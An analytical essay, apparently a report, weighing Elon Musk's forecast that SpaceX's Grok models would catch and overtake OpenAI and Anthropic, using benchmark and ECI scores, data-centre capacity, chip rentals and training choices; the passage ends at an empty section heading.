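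Grok's cost advantage also shrank. Grok 4.7 appears to cost $7.77 per task at its highest effort setting, though the column that figure comes from has no label. Astra's figure is $6.24, even though OpenAI charges more than eight times as much per output token. Grok 4.7 must therefore use far more tokens, and it takes 24.5 minutes per task, up from 13 for Grok 4.6. SpaceX advertised the model as "half the price of comparable models", which is true of its price per token. Lowering the effort helps a little. The next setting down gives the same score for $6.18, and the lowest gives 31 points for $2.92, but Astra scores 43 at its own lowest setting. By late October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at low effort could match Grok 4.7's best score for $0.98.

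### A year on Epoch's scale

The ECI allows a longer view, because Epoch AI places old and new models on one scale.

| Model | Released | ECI | Best model's ECI at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 156.2 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 158.6 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 8.6 |

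In July 2025 Grok was within a point of the highest-scoring model. Over the following year it gained 7 points, while the leading score rose by 15. Grok 4.3's drop below Grok 4.20 could be noise, since their 90% intervals overlap. But the gap at the end of that year is too large to be noise, because Grok 4.5's interval ends at 155.9 and Fable 5's starts at 159.3.

Grok 4.5 was seven or eight months behind. Its score falls between those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which broke that record in December.

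Grok also did worse on the ECI than on the Intelligence Index of the same month. GPT-5.5 led Grok 4.5 by about one point on the Intelligence Index and by nearly five on the ECI, a gap that the frontier usually takes four months to cover. This fits what happened when Artificial Analysis made its tests harder, so the summer index probably overstated how close SpaceX had come.

### Musk's ranking of 14 September

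Ten days before the forecast, Musk ranked SpaceX's coming models in replies on X, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. He put Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0, but not with 5.1, and said that SpaceX still had to fix its performance with images and other non-text material. He said Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might be in the same class as Astra or Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything that existed. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to AGI, Musk answered that AGI would be Grok 5.

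The "two to three months" may have come from that ranking. Grok 4.6 came out 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came out 40 days after that. Two more releases at that pace would bring Grok 4.9 between 30 November and 10 December, well inside the window. Musk did not publish this calculation, and he presumably knew the real training schedule.

Musk's earlier comparisons of finished models had been fair. In July he called Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" with Opus 4.7 (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*), and the two were two points apart on the ECI, with overlapping intervals. His September comparison is harder to accept. Opus 5 was two points ahead of Sol in August, and Astra was six points ahead of Sol in September, so Astra was perhaps four points better than Opus 5. On Version 5, Astra is 22 points ahead of Grok 4.7. Harder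 tests do widen gaps, but they would have to widen this one more than fivefold for Musk to be right.

If Grok 4.7 was further behind than Musk thought, he based his estimate for Grok 4.9 on too small a gap. Grok would then have to close a much larger gap than he had reason to expect, and do so in two releases.

### How fast would Grok have to improve?

Musk's condition was that SpaceX's second derivative, its acceleration, should stay strong. The gap formula given earlier can be turned round to find the acceleration that SpaceX needs to draw level after *T* months:

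*a*ₛ = *a*ᵣ + 2 × [gap(0) − (*v*ₛ − *v*ᵣ) × *T*] / *T*²

Grok's score on version 5 rose from 31 to 35 in the 40 days between its last two releases, so SpaceX's starting speed, *v*ₛ, is about three points a month.

To meet the December deadline, SpaceX only has to match the models of September, so its target is fixed at 55 points, 20 more than Grok 4.7 has. At three points a month, it would reach 44. To reach 55, it would have to average 6.7 points a month from the start, or steadily raise its rate from three points a month by 2.4 each month, to about ten by Christmas. With two releases before the deadline, each would have to add ten points, compared with the four that Grok 4.7 added.

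Grok's rivals are improving too. OpenAI's best score rose by five points between GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, or about two points a month. If the best rival score keeps rising at that rate from Astra's 57, it will reach 69 on 24 March 2027, and Grok will need to gain more than 34 points to pass it. That is an average of 5.7 points a month, which would require Grok's monthly gain to increase by 0.9 points each month. If the rivals gain three points a month instead, Grok's monthly gain would have to increase by 1.2 points each month. Both figures are based on the rivals improving at a constant rate.

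On these numbers, the December deadline is harder to meet than the March one. If SpaceX accelerated enough to match Astra by 24 December and then kept accelerating, in about the third week of January it would pass a rival gaining two points a month. Musk's two dates are therefore consistent with each other, and March looks cautious if SpaceX meets the December deadline.

The ECI gives a similar picture, starting from Grok 4.5's score of 153.9 on 8 July. With the two-point allowance, SpaceX would need a score of 164 to match Astra's September score of 166. To lead in March, it would have to pass about 174 if the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year.

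| Scale | Pace needed to match by 24 December | Pace needed to lead by 24 March | Grok's earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index version 5, points a month | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| ECI, points a year | 22 | 28 | 7 |

The ECI row includes any gains that Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 had already made by September. Even so, SpaceX would have to improve three times as fast as it did in the year to July to catch up, and four times as fast to take the lead.

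### Was Grok accelerating at all?

At least three scores are needed to tell whether Grok's progress was speeding up. Version 5 has only two Grok models, so it can't be used to test Musk's claim. The August version has three. Grok 4.3 scored 38 points at the end of April, Grok 4.5 scored 56 in early July and Grok 4.6 scored 61 in mid-August. Grok was improving quickly, but its progress slowed from 7.9 points a month before July to 4.3 a month afterwards.

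Starting the comparison earlier reverses the result. Grok gained only about two points a month between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, on the index used at the time, so its progress sped up greatly between spring and July. The second derivative was therefore strongly positive when measured in July but negative by August.

Small errors in the scores can also change the forecast a lot. Suppose each of the three scores on the August version is off by about one point, at random. The acceleration would then be off by about one point per month each month. A six-month forecast multiplies the acceleration by 18, which is half of six squared, so the forecast for March would be off by some 17 points, most of the gap SpaceX has to close.

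The shape of the scale can also make steady progress look uneven. If a model's underlying ability rises by five points with every release, and its test scores follow the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with the steepness of 0.2 from the earlier example, the scores run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains rise from 7 points per release to 23 and then fall back to 7. The slowdown in August could come from tests on which scores were already close to the maximum, and the jump on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 20% to 38% came on the steep part of such a curve.

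This should affect the ECI less, since Epoch AI built it so that a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Grok gained 0.7 points a month from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, and 0.4 a month from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5. It improved faster after Grok 4.3, gaining 4.7 points in twelve weeks. That is a rate of 21 a year, almost exactly what the December deadline requires, but more than half of the gain only reversed the drop from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3.

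### Why followers catch up quickly and then stop

A company that is behind can improve faster than the leader without being better at research, because it can read about methods the leader had to discover, hire people who have used them and skip the failures. Between early June and mid-July 2026, SpaceX, Moonshot, Meta and the Chinese company Z.AI came within ten points of first place on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. Four companies are unlikely to have made separate breakthroughs in the same six weeks. By September Meta had passed SpaceX, so Grok's rise wasn't the fastest of the group.

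A simple model describes what happens next. Suppose that the follower closes a fixed share *k* of the gap every month, while the leader moves ahead at speed *v*ᵣ:

change in gap per month = *v*ᵣ − *k* × gap

When the gap is wide, the second term is large and the follower gains quickly. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy, and the gap settles at *v*ᵣ / *k*, where the follower improves exactly as fast as the leader. The frontier gains about 1.2 points a month on the ECI. If SpaceX closed 15% of the gap each month, a figure picked for illustration, it would end up permanently about eight points behind, close to Grok 4.5's gap of 8.6 points.

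The leaders' progress also sped up, but in a single step. Epoch's best score has risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, the best score rose at a steady rate, as one would expect once everybody had adopted a new method. SpaceX's fast progress in the spring and early summer could be a similar step, resulting from a model three times the size of its last one. To keep accelerating for six months, SpaceX would need one such step after another.

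SpaceX could still overtake its rivals by finding improvements they don't have, a possibility that the model above excludes by assumption. The releases up to September show that SpaceX could catch up quickly, but they provide much less evidence that it could do anything its rivals hadn't done first.

### Three years against six and ten

The ages Musk gave for Anthropic and OpenAI in his argument from youth are roughly right. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and OpenAI in December 2015, so he overstated Anthropic's age by a few months and understated OpenAI's by almost a year. He seems to reason that a company that has come nearly as far in a third of the time must be moving faster.

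That's correct as an average over the company's whole life. OpenAI took more than seven years to produce GPT-4, which has an ECI score of 126. xAI passed that score within seventeen months of its launch, when an updated Grok-2 scored 131 in December 2024. But Musk launched xAI four months after GPT-4 came out, with a team drawn mostly from Google and DeepMind, so it could use methods that had already worked and had people who knew them. A lifetime average is also a poor guide to current speed. In the year to July 2026, the most recent period with ECI scores for both xAI and the frontier, xAI gained about half as much as the frontier did.

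Anthropic is better evidence for Musk, since it overtook a company five years older. Its Claude 3.5 Sonnet took first place on the ECI in June 2024, about a point ahead of OpenAI's best model. But Anthropic was about three and a half years old then, and xAI was well behind at nearly the same age, a little over three, when Musk posted. A slow start doesn't explain the gap, because xAI had come within a point of the lead when it was two.

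Being newer to AI would help SpaceX if it meant the company still had easy improvements to make that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Those improvements could bring Grok level with its rivals but would not put it ahead.

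## Does SpaceX have the computing power to take the lead?

SpaceX owns one of the world's three largest AI data centres, by Epoch AI's estimates, and few companies, if any, build them faster. But it rents a large share of its chips to Anthropic and Google, and Musk expected only about a tenth of its computing power to go into training Grok. Most of the capacity it plans for 2027 will also arrive too late to affect a model released by 24 March.

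### What Musk said about hardware

Musk ended his September thread by praising SpaceX for quickly bringing a huge amount of computing power online, which he called very hard. In IT之家's translation, he added that the company would only get better at it. He presented this industry-wide difficulty as an advantage for SpaceX, and InternetUA also read infrastructure as one of the main advantages he was counting on. He gave no sign in the posts that he thought a shortage of computing power was holding Grok back.

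Seven weeks earlier, on SpaceX's earnings call of 4 August, Musk had called data centres on the ground "a trivial problem compared to making gigantic reusable rockets" (SpaceX, 2026). This is compatible with his later remark if he meant that the work is hard for companies that don't build rockets.

The hardware remark came straight after the one about the toaster. If good-enough models will do for most jobs, the company with the most data centre capacity has the advantage, because it can run them for the most customers. But running more copies of Grok doesn't make it better than Fable. For the forecast to come true, SpaceX has to use its computing power to build a more capable model.

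### From electricity to a trained model

AI companies usually state their computing power in gigawatts, the electric power their data centres can draw. One gigawatt is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The power runs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training a model requires an enormous number of these calculations.

SpaceX's newest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 440,000 Nvidia chips and 946 megawatts of IT power, meaning power for the computing hardware itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) bases these figures on the prospectus SpaceX filed before selling shares and on satellite images of the cooling equipment. That is 2.15 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt of IT power runs about 465,000 chips. Cooling and electrical losses add to the power needed, and Epoch AI assumes by default that a site run by a company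 like SpaceX needs up to 1.4 times its IT power in total.

At full speed, Colossus 2 can do 2.2 × 10²¹ calculations a second at 8-bit precision, a less exact number format that speeds up the work. That works out to about 2.3 × 10²¹ calculations a second per gigawatt of its chips.

The work in a pretraining run is roughly

operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. If a model the size of Grok 4.5, with 1.5 trillion parameters, learned from 100 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible number, the run would need 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

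Chips never reach their full speed in training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from each other. At 30% of full speed, one gigawatt would finish the run in about 15 days. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The run would take less time if the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. It would take longer with more precise number formats, a bigger model or more data.

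### Training, experiments and customers

A company can't give all its chips to one such run. Epoch AI lists three uses for AI data centres: experimenting on models, training them and deploying them. Researchers test new methods on small models before risking a large run, and most of these tests never lead to a product. Deployment, or inference, means running finished models for customers. The computing power it needs grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request. Reinforcement learning is part of training, but it resembles inference because the model has to make many attempts at every task.

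On the August call, an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide the capacity it was adding in 2027. Musk said he expected the share used for training Grok to fall over time to "maybe 10%", with far more going to inference and renting out chips. He didn't say what the share was at the time.

If SpaceX used a tenth of its computing power, the 15-day run from the example would take 75 days with the roughly two gigawatts it expected to have at the end of 2026, and about three and a half months with the 1.4 gigawatts it had in June. At either speed, SpaceX could hardly have started pretraining a model after Musk's posts and had it ready by 24 December.

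The 10% may be an average, though. SpaceX could give one run a much larger block of chips for a few weeks, leaving fewer for experiments or for Grok's users, and make up for it afterwards. It had also started early on Grok 5, which was already training at Colossus 2 according to the prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted in May.

### How much SpaceX has

On the August call, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up from 1 gigawatt three months earlier and 0.4 a year earlier. He expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. These are nameplate figures, the power the equipment could use if all of it ran at once.

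Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 supports Musk's boast about speed. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. A second cluster of 110,000 was running by April 2026, and another 220,000 chips by June. SpaceX moved this quickly partly by generating its own electricity with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

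Musk said in August that SpaceX's total might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5" at the end of 2027. InternetUA, citing Barron's, reported this as a plan for 10 gigawatts, which is slightly more definite than what he said. SpaceX raised the target to at least 13 gigawatts on 20 October, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares the company's plans with its cash. The newsletter estimated that 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027.

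Musk said the limiting factor was memory, the chips that hold data for the GPUs. By his figures, the supply of memory grows by around 20% a year and demand by 200%. He does not expect to run short of electricity. He said he wanted far more power and cooling than chips, because the chips are the expensive part. He set a tentative target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027, but expected to get about 15.

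### What SpaceX rents out

SpaceX agreed to rent chips to Anthropic in May and to Google in June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gave the number of chips and the monthly payments in Fortune, and Bavto (2026) gave the dates and rough totals on the data-centre site Baxtel. The price per chip follows from their figures.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
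| Term | May 2026 to May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Total | About $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| Monthly price per chip | About $3,800 | About $8,400 |

Bavto attributes only about 220,000 chips to Anthropic because he counts just the older data centre, Colossus 1, which Anthropic has to itself. The remaining 105,000 are probably at Colossus 2, where Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user from June. That would be almost the size of one of the site's first two clusters.

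Google pays more than twice as much per chip, perhaps because its chips are newer. Prices were also rising. Johnsen said that each new agreement had better terms for SpaceX than the last.

In July SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. Johnsen didn't name the customers. The contracts cover almost exactly the six months in which Musk later predicted SpaceX would take the lead. At Google's price, they would take up about another 130,000 chips.

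The day after Musk's posts, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that adding the 660,000 GPUs would bring SpaceX's total to nearly 1.44 million. SpaceX therefore had about 780,000 at the time. Anthropic's 325,000 were 42% of those, and Google's share would have raised the figure to 56% if SpaceX had added nothing before October. SpaceX has to use the rest to train Grok, run experiments and serve the users of Grok, X and Cursor.

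According to the prospectus, either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, considers such short notice a danger to SpaceX's rental business, since a customer could leave as easily as SpaceX could take the chips back. One unnamed customer accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concluded that the customer was probably Anthropic.

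### How much its rivals have

The best single-date comparison covers individual sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for early November. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the last column applies that factor.

| Site | Used by | IT power (megawatts) | Likely range (megawatts) |
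|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,037 | 741–1,452 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 676–1,324 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 | 589–1,154 |

The ranges overlap so much that any of the three could be the largest. Electrical power is also a poor measure of how much computing the chips do. In a separate ranking of sites by computing power, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would be first from July 2026 until October 2027.

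The size of SpaceX's biggest data centre is therefore unlikely to explain why Grok 4.7 trails GPT-6 Astra by 22 points. However, SpaceX shares that site with one of the rivals it is trying to beat, and has less total compute than that rival.

In early November, Anthropic probably had more computing power than SpaceX kept for itself, and may have had more than twice as much. The chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX use roughly 0.6 gigawatts, if they draw as much power as the average SpaceX chip. Together with Amazon's New Carlisle site, that gave Anthropic at least 1.6 gigawatts. SpaceX had between 1.4 gigawatts, its total in June, and the 2 gigawatts it expected to have by the end of the year. After subtracting what it rents to Anthropic and Google, it had about 0.6 to 1.2 gigawatts for its own use.

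OpenAI's 0.8 gigawatts at Abilene is likewise only a minimum, since it covers one site. Google has far more capacity than any of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared SpaceX's 13-gigawatt plan to everything Google has built since 1999 (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*). Much of Google's capacity runs search, video and other companies' software, so its AI models get only part of it. Google still chose to rent 110,000 more chips from SpaceX, which suggests that chips were scarce.

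### How much could be working by March 2027?

Epoch AI expects a third building at Colossus 2 to be finished around 25 February 2027, bringing the site to 1,531 megawatts. The planned cooling supports only about 1,390 megawatts, so the site would need mobile coolers to reach full capacity. If nothing else changed, SpaceX would have about 2 gigawatts in March, which is what Johnsen had promised for December.

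Counting the 660,000 additional chips that Morales reported gives a higher figure. At 2.15 kilowatts each, they would add 1.4 gigawatts, bringing the total to about 2.8. But SpaceX was still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them fully online, so a reasonable estimate for March is between 2 and 2.8 gigawatts.

It could be higher if construction goes very well. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November and reported building times of about five months for a new building in Memphis and four for a site in Mississippi. At those speeds, a building begun in November would be finished in March or April. SemiAnalysis sells data on this industry and had defended SpaceX's plans against sceptics, so it has a stake in being right, but it had also located more than 9 of the planned 13 gigawatts.

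That is too late for Musk's forecast, because a model must be trained before anyone can use it. Suppose pretraining takes 75 days, as in the earlier example, and reinforcement learning and safety tests take another month. To release the model by 24 March, SpaceX would have to start pretraining by about 9 December. Chips that start work in January could speed up the later part of pretraining, and chips that arrive in February could still help with reinforcement learning. Chips that arrive in March could do little except serve customers.

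Meeting the December deadline depended almost entirely on the hardware SpaceX already had in September. OpenAI and Anthropic are also adding capacity, so even the chips that arrive in time may not improve SpaceX's relative position.

### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX also plans to put solar-powered AI chips on satellites. In February 2026, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30 months" (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). That would be between August 2028 and February 2029, at least seventeen months after his deadline for SpaceX to take the lead.

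SpaceX's first AI satellites could come sooner. Musk said in August that the company would start launching them in 2027. Each would carry essentially one of Nvidia's NVL72 computers, which contain 72 GPUs. Matching 200 megawatts of computing on the ground, or about 93,000 GPUs, would take nearly 1,300 satellites. For the satellites to train a model by 24 March, SpaceX would have to launch all of them in the first weeks of 2027.

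Musk's larger plan, in which SpaceX would launch more AI capacity each year than exists on Earth, requires about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX's record is 165, set in 2025. Its new rocket, Starship, was still in testing when he spoke in August, and he said its next flight would be the first to put working communication satellites into their final orbit. By Musk's own dates, orbital data centres would come too late to affect the six-month forecast.

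### Is SpaceX selling what it needs to win?

There is good evidence that SpaceX had chips to spare when it made the Anthropic deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the company ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

Such problems are serious in a large training run because the chips have to combine their results after every step, so the slowest chip or connection holds up all the rest. Leading runs may also outgrow single sites, and a company that can't join its sites together gains less from owning several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that, on current trends, the largest run in two years' time could use the equivalent of 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million in August and should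 have 1.8 million after its third building opens.

Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez therefore called the rented capacity unused, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* described it as dormant. But chips unsuitable for a giant training run can still be used to answer users' questions or run experiments. SpaceX could have moved that work to Colossus 1 and freed newer chips for training. The technical problems also don't explain why SpaceX rented out part of Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5.

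By November, SpaceX no longer treated its chips as spare. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk had warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, and that he was sidelining projects such as Grok Imagine, which makes images and videos. According to Ehsan, Musk measured success in AI by revenue per GPU. By that measure, a training run has to compete with renting out the same chips. At the price Google pays, the 93,000 chips in the 75-day example would rent for about $1.9 billion. Musk also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities.

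The argument for renting out chips is that the income pays for more of them. Colossus 2 cost about $81,000 per chip, including buildings and equipment, so the rent on one chip at Google's price covers the cost of a new one in a little under ten months. Johnsen likewise said that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year. From October, the Anthropic, Google and July contracts together bring in about $9.9 billion a quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts capital spending in the third quarter at $19.6 billion, so the rent could pay for about half of spending at that rate.

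Rent from chips still makes up less than half of SpaceX's revenue, although Udinmwen wrote that it makes up most of it. Gerut reported that AI brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, or 52%, but that figure includes Grok and X as well as rented chips. Anthropic's full fee for the quarter would have been $3.75 billion, or about 26% of the total, and Google's payments didn't begin until October.

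The argument for renting out chips is strong over several years but fails over six months. Even at Google's price, six months of rent on ten chips buys only about six new ones, and SpaceX needs four or five months to build a place to put them. SpaceX also didn't need the income yet, since it had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough for about five quarters of spending at the current rate. If memory limits the supply of chips, as Musk said, SpaceX is giving up the use of scarce chips for cash it already has plenty of.

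Grok would not necessarily lead even if SpaceX had kept every chip. The company still has enough compute for a run like the one in the example, and it could give Grok more by taking chips from other internal uses. Renting out chips mainly slows SpaceX somewhat and limits how many experiments it can run, but it needs both speed and experiments to improve Grok faster than its rivals improve their own models.

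SpaceX could still take chips back from Anthropic, and Musk had said that it might, but in July he reportedly said that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. The contract requires only 90 days' notice, but that is long enough to make taking the chips back useless for meeting the forecast. If SpaceX had given notice on the day of Musk's posts, it would have had the chips back on 23 December, one day before the first deadline. If it gave notice on 6 December, it would get them back on 6 March, with 18 days left to train and release a model.

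## Apart from computing power, what decides how fast Grok improves?

How much a company gets out of its chips depends on the size of its model, the data and tasks it trains the model on, the software that runs the training, and the people in charge. SpaceX changed all of these in 2026. Most of the changes fixed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't have, so these changes are more likely to help Grok catch up than to put it ahead. The biggest gain could come from the new training software, which also delayed Grok 4.8.

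### Bigger models

A model with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can store more facts and recognise more patterns. Grok 4.8, unreleased when Musk posted, has about five times as many parameters as Grok 4.3.

| Model | Parameters | Growth | What else SpaceX changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | About 0.5 trillion | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | 3 times | Cleaner data, new methods, data from Cursor |
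| Grok 4.6 | 1.5 trillion | None | Longer supplemental training, better examples |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | 1.4 times | Longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | 1.2 times | New software, revised examples |

Musk is the original source of both figures. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported the one for Grok 4.7 in *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, and IT之家 reported the one for Grok 4.8 in *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026).

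Size alone doesn't settle how good a model is. A common approximation for the prediction error left after pretraining is

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

where *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and *E* is the error that remains however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers measure. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found an *α* of about 0.34, using much smaller models. If that holds for Grok, tripling its size cut the second term by 31%. The step to Grok 4.7 cut it by another 11%, and the step to Grok 4.8 by 6%. Growth in size was therefore adding less with each release, which is the opposite of acceleration.

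A larger model also doesn't reduce the third term or fix bad data. Before Grok 4.5 came out, Musk said that V8, the base model behind the public Grok, was limited by the quality of its training data, Coinlive reported. He attributed the gains of its successor, V9, to cleaner data and better training methods as well as size.

SpaceX can improve Grok without adding parameters. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6, which the company built from Grok 4.5, gained 12 points on DeepSWE, a coding test. Grok 4.7 gained six points, although its base model was 40% larger.

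Michael Truell, the head of Cursor, gives model size more weight. According to BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition*, he called scale the only remaining moat in AI. He estimated that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had fewer than 2 trillion parameters and that only Anthropic had moved to about 10 trillion. If he is right, Grok 4.8 is about a quarter of the size of Anthropic's biggest models. But he also doubted that OpenAI could close the gap by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 in September, so OpenAI either built a much larger model sooner than he expected or caught up without one.

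Cursor's Composer 2.5 is further evidence against him. Cursor took a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code and applied reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare. Grok 4.5 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, so two models with the same total number of parameters can use very different amounts of computation per token.

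### What SpaceX got from Cursor

Musk acknowledged that Grok "is currently behind in coding", according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*. SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor in April 2026 and exercised it in June, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). Cursor had plenty of programmers using its product but too few chips, which it said had held back its training.

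Public code mostly shows finished programs. Cursor's records also show what a developer asked for, what the AI agent tried, which error came up and how somebody fixed it. A model working through a long programming job must produce this kind of sequence itself. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included trillions of tokens of such data, which SpaceXAI describes as anonymised. According to SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*, the training text totalled more than 10 trillion tokens, including posts on X, scientific papers and legal documents. Cursor's exact share of that total is unknown, but it wasn't trivial.

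It's harder to say how much the Cursor data helped. Grok 4.5 was far better than Grok 4.3, but SpaceX had also tripled the model's size and cleaned up the other data. Musk said V9 was already performing very well before SpaceX added the Cursor data. Nobody has published scores for a version of Grok 4.5 trained without it.

Grok 4.5's score on CursorBench is inflated because an old copy of Cursor's own code was accidentally included in the model's training data. Cursor disclosed the error, left the benchmark out of the launch results, and has removed the copy for later models.

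OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from how people use their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, within the limits of their privacy terms. The purchase gave SpaceX something its rivals already had. Customers may also refuse to share their code. In July a researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceX's coding assistant, was uploading entire code repositories to company storage, possibly including passwords and trade secrets. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that SpaceX promised to delete the data.

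### Training on employees' work

SpaceX has one source of data that no other AI company can copy. At a company meeting in August, Musk said he planned to train Grok on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including its employees' work. Joshua Hong reported in Fortune (*‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, 2026) that SpaceX had not explained which information it would use or how it would handle employees' data.

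SpaceX's employees have probably written little text compared with what Grok 4.5 trained on. If 20,000 employees had each written 5,000 tokens a day for ten working years of 250 days, they would have produced 0.25 trillion tokens, less than 2.5% of Grok 4.5's training data. The figures for staff and output are invented, but the real ones would have to be much higher for the volume to matter. The value would come from material that isn't on the internet, such as failed designs, test results and engineers' reasons for choosing one part over another. SpaceX could also turn old engineering problems into reinforcement learning tasks, because it knows which solutions worked.

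This could make Grok unusually good at engineering, but it's less likely to improve its legal work or medical answers, and Musk's forecast is about overall ability. SpaceX hasn't attributed any of Grok's published results to the plan. Grok 4.7 improved by 11 points on an electrical engineering test, but the company credits the model's gains in general to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning.

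Meta began something similar in April, recording its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to teach AI agents how people use computers. SpaceX's rivals can therefore collect data on office work too, though not on building rockets. About 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording.

### Tasks and rewards

For Grok 4.6, SpaceX had Grok 4.5 regenerate the worked examples used to train the model before reinforcement learning, then used AI models to filter out the bad ones. This method is cheap and quick, but a model can't easily learn from its own answers how to do things it never gets right.

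Reinforcement learning needs tasks of the right difficulty. A model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts at a task, and there is no difference if it always passes or always fails. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve. Cursor designed many of the tasks for Grok 4.5 so that even the best models would fail them. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI favoured problems that take many hours to complete.

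The reward matters as much as the tasks. Musk had planned to release Grok 4.7 on 12 September but postponed it, saying that the penalty for long answers may have been too strong. The model gave up on hard tasks too early and didn't check its work properly. A simple version of such a reward is

reward = success − *λ* × length

with 1 for success, 0 for failure and length in thousands of tokens. Suppose an easy task takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time. Trying it pays as long as *λ* is below 0.19. A hard task that takes 200,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time pays only if *λ* is below 0.0015. A penalty of 0.01 would barely affect the easy task, but would teach the model to abandon the hard one.

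SpaceX seems to have fixed this in nine days. It advertised Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its work more carefully. The episode shows that one badly chosen number can hold back a model with trillions of parameters, and that a good team can correct such a mistake much faster than it can build a data centre.

### Founders out, engineers in

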